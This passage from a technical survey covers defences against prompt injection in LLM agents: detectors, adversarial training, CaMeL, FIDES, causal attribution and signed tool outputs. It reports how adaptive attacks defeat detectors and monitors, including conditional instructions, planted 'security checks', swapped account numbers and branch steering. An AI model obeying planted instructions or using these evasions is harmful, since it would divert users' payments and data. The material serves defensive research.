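| StruQ | Trains the model | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | Search | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks | Search | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Known-answer detection | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
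| MELON | Compares two runs | Search | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly protect against users who make harmful requests themselves. The other ten defenses target planted instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded against spotlighting and sandwiching at rates as low as 1%. Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the same benchmark.

One attack on sandwiching presented the planted task as a security check that the agent had to complete before carrying out the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't help, because the agent is already trying to carry it out and treats the check as part of doing so.

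MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from a planted instruction. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about MELON. When given full details, it found a conditional instruction, much like the one that defeats known-answer detection, that told any system only summarizing the text to ignore the attack.

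Human contestants did even better than the automated attacks. They found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. On a set of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These rates don't predict how often a real attack would succeed. The automated attackers had ample computing power, and when they attacked detectors, they saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A real attacker who plants a line in a supplier's record may get little feedback. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, but not a guarantee.

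### Why fixed tests mislead

A fixed test measures the average success of a list of attacks, while an attacker needs only the best one. If s(a) is the chance that attack *a* succeeds, a test with *n* attacks reports

[s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)] / n

An attacker who can experiment gets close to the highest s(a) of any text they could write. Suppose a filter always stops 99 of 100 known attacks and never stops the other one. Its measured attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries all 100 will find the one that works and can then succeed every time.

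Developers also often build defences using known attacks, so the defences do well on tests with similar attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defences that stopped nearly all attacks on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new ones.

When a gradient attack fails, that is only weak evidence that the defence is secure, because Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient methods unreliable on language models. For example, Zou and colleagues gave an attacker full access to PIShield and 100 rounds of a gradient method, and PIShield still missed at most 2% of attacks.

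Research on image classifiers had already shown that training on a fixed set of altered images gave little protection, whereas generating new attacks throughout training gave some real resistance. Several newer defences against planted instructions take the second approach.

### Training against an attacker that learns

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, train an agent and an attacker together. The attacker can plant text at several points in a task. It sees how the agent responded to earlier attempts and adjusts the next one. At the end of each run, software checks whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task. The agent's reward is

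- 1 if it completed the task and the attack failed,
- −0.2 if it didn't complete the task but the attack failed,
- −1 if the attack succeeded.

An agent that always gives up therefore scores −0.2. An agent that attempts the task and either completes it safely, with probability *p*, or falls for the attack has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1. Attempting is better than giving up whenever *p* is above 40%, so the reward discourages an agent from becoming safe by doing nothing.

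Each side also trains against earlier versions of the other, so that the agent can still resist old attacks. In a final stage, Zhang and colleagues trained the agent to imitate 5,760 successful runs by two stronger models, including runs under attack from the trained attackers. They built the agent on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model.

| Stage of training | Attack success | Task completed safely under attack | Task completed without an attack |
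|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| Practice against attackers | 25.8% | 54.8% | 79.2% |
| Practice and imitation | 0.2% | 76.2% | 80.5% |

The training did not measurably reduce useful work. Imitation produced most of the improvement, but training the attackers also helped. With imitation alone, attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time when the examples came from runs under fixed attacks and 6.0% when they came from runs under the evolving attackers.

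Other attackers did better against the finished agent. When four earlier attackers had two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases. On AgentLAB, a separate benchmark where GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, attacks succeeded 14.1% of the time, down from 37.4% before training.

The main attacker may also have been fairly weak. It succeeded only 0.84% of the time against GPT-5.4, which hadn't had this training. Yet Edelman and colleagues' fake user messages nearly always fooled GPT-5.4, though under conditions that favoured the attacker. The CoER attacker and agent started from the same model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses theirs missed. They don't report any tests against human attackers.

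OpenAI used the same general approach on a much larger scale with GPT-Red, and calls the resulting model, GPT-5.6, "highly robust" to prompt injection. GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that unfold over several turns or use media other than text.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, and that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over.

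### Detectors that block less harmless text

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, tried to reduce false alarms with a detector called AEGIS. Like PIShield, it reads a model's hidden states, but it combines evidence from several layers. At each layer it computes a score, w · h, using a direction

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average hidden states for instructions and for ordinary information, and Σ describes how instructions vary among themselves. This direction separates the two averages while giving little weight to differences in how people phrase instructions. In one version of AEGIS, a layer votes "attack" if its score exceeds a threshold set on harmless text, and the detector flags the text if enough layers agree.

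Voting helps only if the layers make different mistakes. Suppose each of seven layers wrongly flags 10% of harmless texts, and the detector needs four votes. The detector would flag about 0.3% of harmless texts if the layers' errors were independent, but 10% if the layers always erred together. The errors are probably related, because each layer builds on the one before it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical limit on false alarms may be optimistic.

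In the reported tests, AEGIS missed at most 0.2% of attacks. The results table gives a false-alarm rate of 2.9% and the text gives 0.29%, but only the higher figure fits the reported accuracy. At that rate, if false alarms were independent, an agent that read 20 harmless tool outputs would have a 44% chance of at least one, so false alarms could be a considerable problem in long tasks. AEGIS also adds a delay of about 0.12 seconds.

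The tests used eight fixed attacks, and examples from two of them had also been used to build the detector. Nobody adapted an attack to AEGIS, so the results don't address Nasr and colleagues' objection.

In the same tests, PIShield had a false-alarm rate of 82% on a benchmark where Zou and colleagues had measured 1%. This may be because the inputs differed. Zou and colleagues gave the detector only the outside text. If the input also includes the user's request, it always contains an instruction, even when nobody has planted one.

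### Do internal signals track successful attacks?

A detector can score well by catching attacks that would have failed anyway. To check for this, Gupta and Tembey compared five methods on 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts. They put every prompt into the same template, with the user's task first and the outside text after it, so a detector couldn't recognize attacks by their layout. The table gives the AUROC for four of the methods, separately for attacks the model obeyed and attacks it didn't.

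| Method | Qwen3.6: obeyed | Qwen3.6: not obeyed | Gemma 4: obeyed | Gemma 4: not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Exposure probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |

PIShield and the Jacobian lens, which translates hidden states into words the model might be about to use, were worse at detecting attacks that succeeded than attacks that failed. This is probably because both the detector and the model easily recognize blatant attacks, so the attacks that succeed tend to be subtle ones that the detector also misses.

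Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, and it was better at detecting attacks that worked. It may come closer to measuring whether the planted text is affecting the response, which is what matters. But other studies that Gupta and Tembey cite have traced high detection scores to irrelevant cues such as length or position.

The experimenters rewrote some of the attacks to fool the models. Qwen followed 40% of all the attacks on it, and Gemma followed 28%. However, the attackers never saw the detectors' scores. Gupta and Tembey also set no threshold for raising an alarm, so their results don't show how much harmless text each method would block. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a low false-alarm rate in use. In the AEGIS tests, Attention Tracker caught every attack but flagged 39% of harmless inputs.

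### Can developers solve the problem?

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI uses automated attacks to find and fix weaknesses in its browser agent. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". But the company thinks that responding quickly to new attacks can keep reducing the risk in practice, according to a statement quoted by Gizmodo.

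OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering rather than simple commands to override the user. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases is less likely to catch an attack written as a plausible request. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organization, who called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

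If neither the model nor a filter can be relied on, the remaining option is to restrict what a deceived agent can do.

### The false account number

Even a perfect defence against planted instructions would let version (b) of the invoice example through, because the altered record contains no command. With datamarking, the agent would still use the number despite the markers around it, because the system prompt forbids only following instructions in the marked text. PIShield would detect no instruction. Known-answer detection would also pass the record, because the detection model would still repeat the key.

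SecAlign training doesn't help either, because it rewards the model for carrying out the user's request with the data provided, which here means paying the thief.

An attacker can sometimes exploit this by rewriting a command as a factual claim. One attack in the PIShield tests told the model to give a particular wrong answer to a particular question. If the planted text had stated the wrong answer as a fact, it would have contained no instruction for PIShield to detect.

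## Can the surrounding software contain a deceived agent?

The scaffold can block many planted instructions that the model would obey, by limiting what the agent may do after it reads untrusted text. In a 2026 test, the best-known system of this kind, CaMeL, stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 38% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 58% without it. Such systems treat the false account number in version (b) of the invoice example as ordinary data, so they stop that theft only if a rule requires payments to go to accounts that someone has approved independently.

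### Assuming that the model will be deceived

Training and filters are meant to keep a model from following planted instructions. Developers can instead assume that it will follow them and limit the damage. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they accept agents that can do less.

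In the simplest form, the model chooses its tools before it reads anything, and the scaffold disables the rest. As with Dongol's monitor, the payment agent would lose its email tool, so the attack in version (c) would fail. But an instruction to pay a second invoice could still work.

### One model plans and another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them as named variables.

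In the invoice example, the quarantined model would find the account number in the supplier's record, and the software would store it as `$ACCOUNT`. The privileged model would then request a payment of $4,800 to `$ACCOUNT` without seeing the number, which the software would fill in when making the payment. The planted line in version (c) would reach only a model that can't send email.

This leaves a gap that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025, as Willison (2025) recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. Every step of the plan still runs as intended, but the document goes to the attacker.

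Security researchers call this an attack on data flow, the values that pass between steps. It doesn't change control flow, meaning which steps run and in what order.

### CaMeL and the invoice

CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues built, adds labels and rules to the two-model design. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, it might write:

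```
record = look_up_supplier("Acme")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", record)
pay(recipient=account, amount=4800)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels every value with its source and who may read it. The amount comes from the user, while the account number comes from the supplier's record and inherits that record's label. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

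The program has no line that sends email, and nothing in the record can add one, so the attack in version (c) fails. At most, the planted text can make the quarantined model return a wrong account number.

Whether the agent pays that number depends on the policy. Nikolaou and colleagues give this rule for payments:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"Tainted" means derived from an untrusted source, and AG means the rule must hold at every step of every possible run. So the agent may never send money if the recipient or the amount came from untrusted data.

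This rule blocks the theft in version (b), but it also blocks the legitimate payment in version (a). The labels record where a number came from, and both account numbers come from the same record, so they carry the same label. If the company labels its supplier database as trusted, both payments go through.

CaMeL therefore doesn't guarantee protection against all deception. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) separates two properties. An agent has control-flow integrity if every action it takes belongs to a plan derived from the user's request. It has data-flow integrity if the outcomes also stay within what the user authorized when untrusted data affects the run. CaMeL's design provides control-flow integrity if the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and the interpreter works correctly. A poisoned tool description could corrupt the plan.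 Data-flow integrity depends on the labels and policies that people write.

Nikolaou and colleagues also criticize when CaMeL checks its policies. It tests a policy only when a call is due, so a long task may run for many steps before the interpreter blocks it. Their extension, CaMeLoT, maps the program's possible paths and checks them all before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and can rewrite the program. For example, a company could require a phone call to the supplier before every payment, and the model could add the missing step. CaMeLoT only approximates loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

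### What CaMeL costs

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. The attack figures are averages over four fixed attacks, and the times and token counts come from runs under one of them.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash: no defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash: CaMeL | Llama-3.3-70B: no defence | Llama-3.3-70B: CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 16.9% | 0% | 15.5% | 0% |
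| Tasks completed without an attack | 57.6% | 38.0% | 59.8% | 37.0% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 42.7% | 42.5% | 47.7% | 39.3% |
| Seconds per task | 11 | 165 | 14 | 105 |
| Input tokens per task | 11,924 | 126,572 | 22,770 | 89,720 |

Under attack, Gemini did almost as much useful work with CaMeL as without it, because the attacks also disrupted the undefended agent. CaMeL reduced useful work mainly when there was no attack, which is most of the time in ordinary use.

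One reason for the loss is that the planning model has to write code to handle tool results it hasn't seen. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add a description of every tool's output format before CaMeL agents could do reasonably well. The loss is smaller for stronger models. On a benchmark where several agents share professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

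Stronger models also gain less from CaMeL on existing tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attack cases per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5% on GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. The researchers caution that these fixed attacks don't show how well GPT-5.5 would resist an attacker who adapts. The main reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is therefore to guard against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

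*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly written attack cases and found that it lowered the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, while its agent completed 27.5% of tasks. With PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to remove planted instructions, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of tasks. PromptArmor seems to offer the better trade-off on these cases, especially as the percentages fit a set of only 40, in which the difference in security would be two attacks. But when He and colleagues let an attacker adapt to PromptArmor, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from zero to 29.5% on Gemini and 41.0% on Llama.

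How much containment reduces an agent's usefulness also depends on the task. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a simple split between a planner and a reader, without CaMeL's full interpreter, on an agent that summarized web pages. None of 80 disguised attacks succeeded, and nine of ten summaries of harmless pages were still useful. But that task has only one step, and its plan is the same whatever the page contains.

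### Labels in FIDES

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that instead lets the planner choose one step at a time. Information-flow control means labelling data by source and enforcing in code where data with each label may go. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that both systems keep untrusted text out of the planner's context.

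A FIDES label has two parts. The integrity part marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data, and only people who may read both of two items may read data that combines them. If a clerk and a manager may read the ledger, and the manager and the supplier may read the invoice, only the manager may read a report that draws on both.

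Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. One allows an action with real consequences only if trusted data alone determined it. The other allows the agent to send data only to people on that data's list of readers. In version (c), the second policy would block the agent from sending the ledger to the outside address, even if the agent fully obeyed the planted instruction, because that address isn't on the ledger's list.

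When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can ask an isolated model about the contents and restrict the reply to, say, yes or no. A yes-or-no reply carries only one bit of information, which is too little for a planted instruction. A policy may therefore let the planner read it, though an attacker could still change a yes to a no.

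The formal guarantee concerns secrets. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the agent's stored data that agree on everything public, written d₁ ≈ d₂, and let *g* be the combined effect of a particular series of steps. Then

d₁ ≈ d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

The guarantee is that the steps never copy anything secret to a public place. An outsider may still learn something secret from which steps the agent took. For instance, if the agent pays suppliers early only when the company has plenty of cash, an early payment reveals that the bank balance is high. The guarantee also assumes that the labels are right and that the user's messages, the models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

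In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off. With the policies on, none succeeded. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Steps depend on data |
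|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Hiding data in variables let the agent do much of the work that the policies would otherwise have blocked. The exception was the travel tasks, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

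The perfect security score depended on labels chosen with knowledge of the attacks. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company has no list of the attacks it will face, so someone would have to realize that suppliers can edit the notes field in their own records.

Correct labels don't ensure good judgment either. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the description. FIDES allowed the change because the amount was trusted data.

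### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six designs, including the two-model split and CaMeL's approach, and applied them to ten kinds of application.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading any results | Change what goes into the calls |
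| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Distort the answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads untrusted text for one that has them | Corrupt the extracted values |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs | Corrupt the values in the program |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Use tool results, since the pattern targets malicious text in the prompt |

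One example is an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. An ordinary agent might follow instructions in a malicious file and send other documents to the attacker. Under map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still trigger a false yes and be included, but the attacker could achieve the same by submitting a convincing fake invoice.

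### When the plan depends on the data

Some users want the agent to take instructions from what it reads. Many AgentDojo banking tasks tell the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, and FIDES blocks most of the resulting payments and account changes because the file is untrusted. The software can't distinguish the bill the user meant from one an attacker wrote. The defence by He et al. doesn't aim to cover the most extreme cases, such as a request to complete every item on a to-do list that an attacker can edit.

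Agents that operate a computer through its screen have this problem at almost every step, because the right place to click depends on what the screen shows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that writes branches in advance for situations such as a login page or a cookie notice. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of unrestricted frontier models.

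An attacker can't add an action to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The plan already includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The payment agent would have a similar weakness if its plan added a late fee to overdue invoices. A supplier could collect the fee by changing the due date in its record.

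CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction as trusted text and added the email to its plan.

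Their remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool, and the receiving agent's planner can't read the data channel. With this change, all 949 attacks on each of the five models failed. The change lowered the success rate on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

### Checking what caused an action

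Another approach lets the agent read everything and checks each proposed action for signs that untrusted text caused it. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, do this by removing parts of the context one at a time. If *Y* is the proposed tool call and *C* the full context, the influence of a part *X* is

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

A smaller model estimates the probabilities. By default, CausalArmor raises an alarm if a tool result influences the call more than the user's request does.

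Suppose, using invented figures, that the payment agent has a 60% probability of proposing to email the ledger. Without the user's request, the probability would be 50%, and without the supplier's record, 0.1%. The request has an influence of 0.18 and the record 6.4, so CausalArmor raises an alarm. Another model removes the instructions from the record, and the software blanks out the reasoning the agent has produced since reading them. The agent then chooses again.

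The legitimate payment might also raise an alarm. The account number appears only in the record, and without it the agent would have to guess the digits, so the record strongly influences the call. The payment could still go through because the cleaning model is instructed to keep facts, but the model would also keep a thief's account number for the same reason.

Kim and colleagues bound the chance that an attack succeeds in a task with *T* steps and *M* possible malicious actions:

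P(success) ≤ T · M · e^−(β + γ)

β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action once the untrusted text is removed, and γ measures how strongly the cleaned text favours the right action over a malicious one. With ten steps and five malicious actions, the bound is about 0.2% if β + γ is 10. If the sum is 3, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. The result assumes that the cleaning works, and Kim and colleagues don't measure γ directly.

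CausalArmor kept attack success close to zero on AgentDojo. Kim and colleagues also tested it on DoomArena, in which an attacking model reads the conversation and writes planted text to suit it. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time without a defence and 3.7% with CausalArmor, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. Kim and colleagues say CaMeL can't run on DoomArena because the user and the agent converse throughout the task. The attacking model adapted to the conversation, which is easier than adapting to the defence. Kim and colleagues warn that someone who knows how CausalArmor works could spread an instruction over several tool results, so that no single result has much influence.

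AttriGuard, a system by He and colleagues, runs each step twice. The second run uses tool results rewritten to keep the facts but make the text less likely to direct the agent. The rewriting turns structured data into plain sentences and changes "you should send the report" into a statement that the text recommends sending it. If the agent proposes the same call in both runs, AttriGuard allows it. If the function is the same but the details differ, another model decides whether to allow it.

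In tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, no fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard on any of four models. He et al. then gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence, reports of which calls it blocked, and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. For this test, they also added a stricter rewriting step to AttriGuard that weakens stated reasons for acting. The attacker succeeded in four cases on Gemini (6.6%) and six on Llama (9.8%). The same method broke MELON, another defence that compares two runs, in 82.0% of cases on Gemini. AttriGuard therefore held up much better than MELON, but it offers no guarantee and roughly triples the time per task.

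In version (b), the rewritten record would still give the thief's account number, so both runs would propose the same payment and AttriGuard would allow it.

### Keeping only the fields the agent needs

Tools often return more than the agent needs, and attackers can easily hide instructions in the extra data. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a defense in which a model states in advance what data it expects, in what format and within what limits, then extracts only that data from the result. The payment agent would receive the account number without the notes field, so it would never see the instruction in version (c).

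This doesn't work when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarize. For those cases, Yu and colleagues show the text to a model and see whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, the model removes the part that caused the call. As with known-answer detection, an attacker might get past this check with an instruction that takes effect only during the real task.

Yu and colleagues tested the defence on AgentDojo against three fixed attacks, but none that adapted to it. The defence cut the strongest attack's success rate from 26.5% to 0.5% on gpt-oss-120b and from 29.8% to 0.1% on Qwen3-32B. But it also cut the share of tasks completed without an attack from 61.9% to 48.5% on gpt-oss-120b and from 83.5% to 45.4% on Qwen3-32B.

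They acknowledge that their method doesn't stop false facts. In their example, a user asks the agent to pay a Doctor John, and the lookup returns an attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the right format and the agent makes no unauthorized call, so the method allows the payment to the attacker.

### Approved payees

A policy can stop version (b) if it compares the account number with something the thief can't change. The company could keep a list of approved accounts and have CaMeL's interpreter refuse payments to any other. The list would have to be separate from the supplier database, or it would soon include the thief's number.

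Such a list also interrupts far less work than a ban on untrusted recipients. In the earlier invented example, 2% of records are forged and 1% of honest suppliers have changed banks. Out of 10,000 payments, the ban stops every one, while the list stops 200 thefts and 98 honest changes. Someone still has to decide which of those 298 payments to allow.

### Human approval

CaMeL can prompt the user to approve an action that its policies don't allow automatically. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues add that attackers can manipulate the approver. Willison expects users who face constant requests to start saying yes to everything. He mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

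The number of requests depends largely on the policies, which someone has to write and keep up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds such policies hard to think through. The tests of CaMeL and FIDES used simulated services, so they don't measure how many requests real staff would face or how carefully staff would read them.

The content of the request also matters, because a clerk who sees only an account number and a button has little basis for a decision. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that tracing where data came from could make human checks more effective. CaMeL's labels could supply that information, for example by showing that the account number came from a record the supplier can edit and doesn't match the approved list. The clerk could then call the supplier using a phone number from an old contract.

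## What do signatures and receipts prove about a tool output?

A valid signature on a tool output shows that it came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. If the request included a fresh random number, the signature can also show that the output is new. Signatures don't show that an output is true or harmless, and MCP doesn't require them. Scaffolds can also keep signed receipts of tool calls, which help expose an agent that reports results it never received.

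### Hashes, codes and signatures

These methods all use a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length (here 256 bits). Changing one digit of an account number gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. But a hash alone doesn't prevent tampering, because an attacker can change the record and compute a new hash to match.

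A message authentication code adds a secret key K, which the sender and receiver share. The most common kind, HMAC, is

HMAC(K, m) = H((K ⊕ p₁) ‖ H((K ⊕ p₂) ‖ m))

where *m* is the message, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ combines the key with two fixed patterns, p₁ and p₂. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. Someone without K can't compute the code for an altered message. But the receiver could have computed it too, so it can't convince a third party, such as a bank, that the sender wrote the message.

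A digital signature avoids this problem by using two keys: a private one for signing and a public one for checking. In Ed25519, a widely used scheme, the private key is a number *a* and the public key is A = aB, where B is a fixed point on a curve. Computing A from *a* is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to go back. To sign *m*, the sender picks a one-time secret number *r* and computes

R = rB, k = H(R ‖ A ‖ m), S = r + ka

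The signature is the pair (R, S). Anyone with the public key can check that SB = R + kA, which holds because (r + ka)B = rB + k(aB). If someone changes the message, k changes and the equation fails.

### One signed reply

Suppose the payment agent from the invoice example looks up the supplier Acme. A signed reply could work as follows, combining features of several proposals:

1. **Request.** The scaffold sends the lookup with a call identifier and a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
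2. **Canonical form.** The server writes the record in a fixed format, for example with the fields in alphabetical order and no optional spaces. Otherwise, two programs could write the same record differently and get different hashes.
3. **Hash.** The server hashes the request and the reply.
4. **Signature.** The server signs the two hashes together with its own name, the tool's name, the call identifier, the nonce and the time.
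5. **Check.** The scaffold recomputes the hashes, checks the signature with the public key it already holds for that server, and confirms that the identifier and nonce belong to a request still awaiting a reply.

The signature has to cover the request as well as the reply. Otherwise, someone on the network could change the supplier's name in the request but not the nonce, and the server would sign a genuine, fresh record for the wrong supplier.

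The sender can also choose the nonce. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an extension to MCP in which every message carries a timestamp, a nonce and an HMAC. The receiver rejects messages that are more than 30 seconds old or carry a nonce it has already seen.

### Why the model shouldn't do the check

Computing a hash takes thousands of exact steps, and a single mistake changes the result. A language model could make such a mistake, or skip the calculation and accept the signature because it is marked valid in the record. If the secret key were in the model's prompt, a planted instruction could also make the model reveal it. Giving the model a separate tool for checking signatures doesn't help much, because the model could fail to call it or ignore the result.

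The scaffold should therefore do the check and withhold any reply that fails, because agents often ignore warnings, as Dip and colleagues found.

### What the check proves about the invoice

The hash no longer matches if someone changes Acme's account number between the server and the scaffold, and the nonce is wrong if someone replays last year's record. But if a thief has persuaded a clerk to edit the supplier database, the server signs the false record and it passes every test.

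In the table, "yes" means that the check proves the property.

| What happens | Origin | Integrity | Freshness | Truth | Scaffold's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Accept |
| An impostor without the key writes the reply | No | No | No | No | Reject |
| Someone alters the reply in transit | No | No | No | No | Reject |
| Someone replays an old reply | Yes | Yes | No | No | Reject |
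| A thief edits the supplier's record | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Accept |
| A supplier plants an instruction in its record | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Accept |
| The server cuts the invoice short before signing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Accept |
| A thief steals the server's private key | No | No | No | No | Accept |

The check also covers the record only until it reaches the scaffold, so the operator of a router between the scaffold and the model can still change the account number. The scaffold can catch this by keeping the verified record and comparing its account number with the one in the payment call before paying.

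### Linking a key to a server

A signature is useful only if the scaffold knows whose key it is checking. In AttestMCP, an authority issues each server a certificate, which is a signed statement of who the server is and what it may do. Companies would prove that they control their internet domain, and open-source developers would prove that they control their package registry account.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that each server publish a signed document at a standard web address. The document gives the server's identity, publisher, version and security clearance, and names the key that signed it. The agent's application must already trust that key.

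Maloyan and Namiot tested AttestMCP on 847 attack scenarios with three older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attack success fell from 52.8% to 12.4%. The signatures probably account for little of this drop. The attackers either planted text in content that a server retrieved or controlled a server themselves, and either way, the server can validly sign the malicious output. AttestMCP also asks the user before data passes from one server to another, and labels prompts from servers so that they can't pass as the user's.

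In a separate test of these restrictions, asking the user reduced the success rate of attacks across servers from 61.3% to 31.7%. Forbidding all transfers reduced it to 8.7%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 94.2% to 61.8%. The reported rate for AttestMCP as a whole is also 8.7%, although it asks by default rather than forbidding transfers, so its effect on ordinary work is unclear. The delay is small, with a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message at first and 2.4 milliseconds once the client has stored the certificate.

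Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, propose signing each tool's definition, meaning its name, description and input format. For a tool *t*, the server would publish

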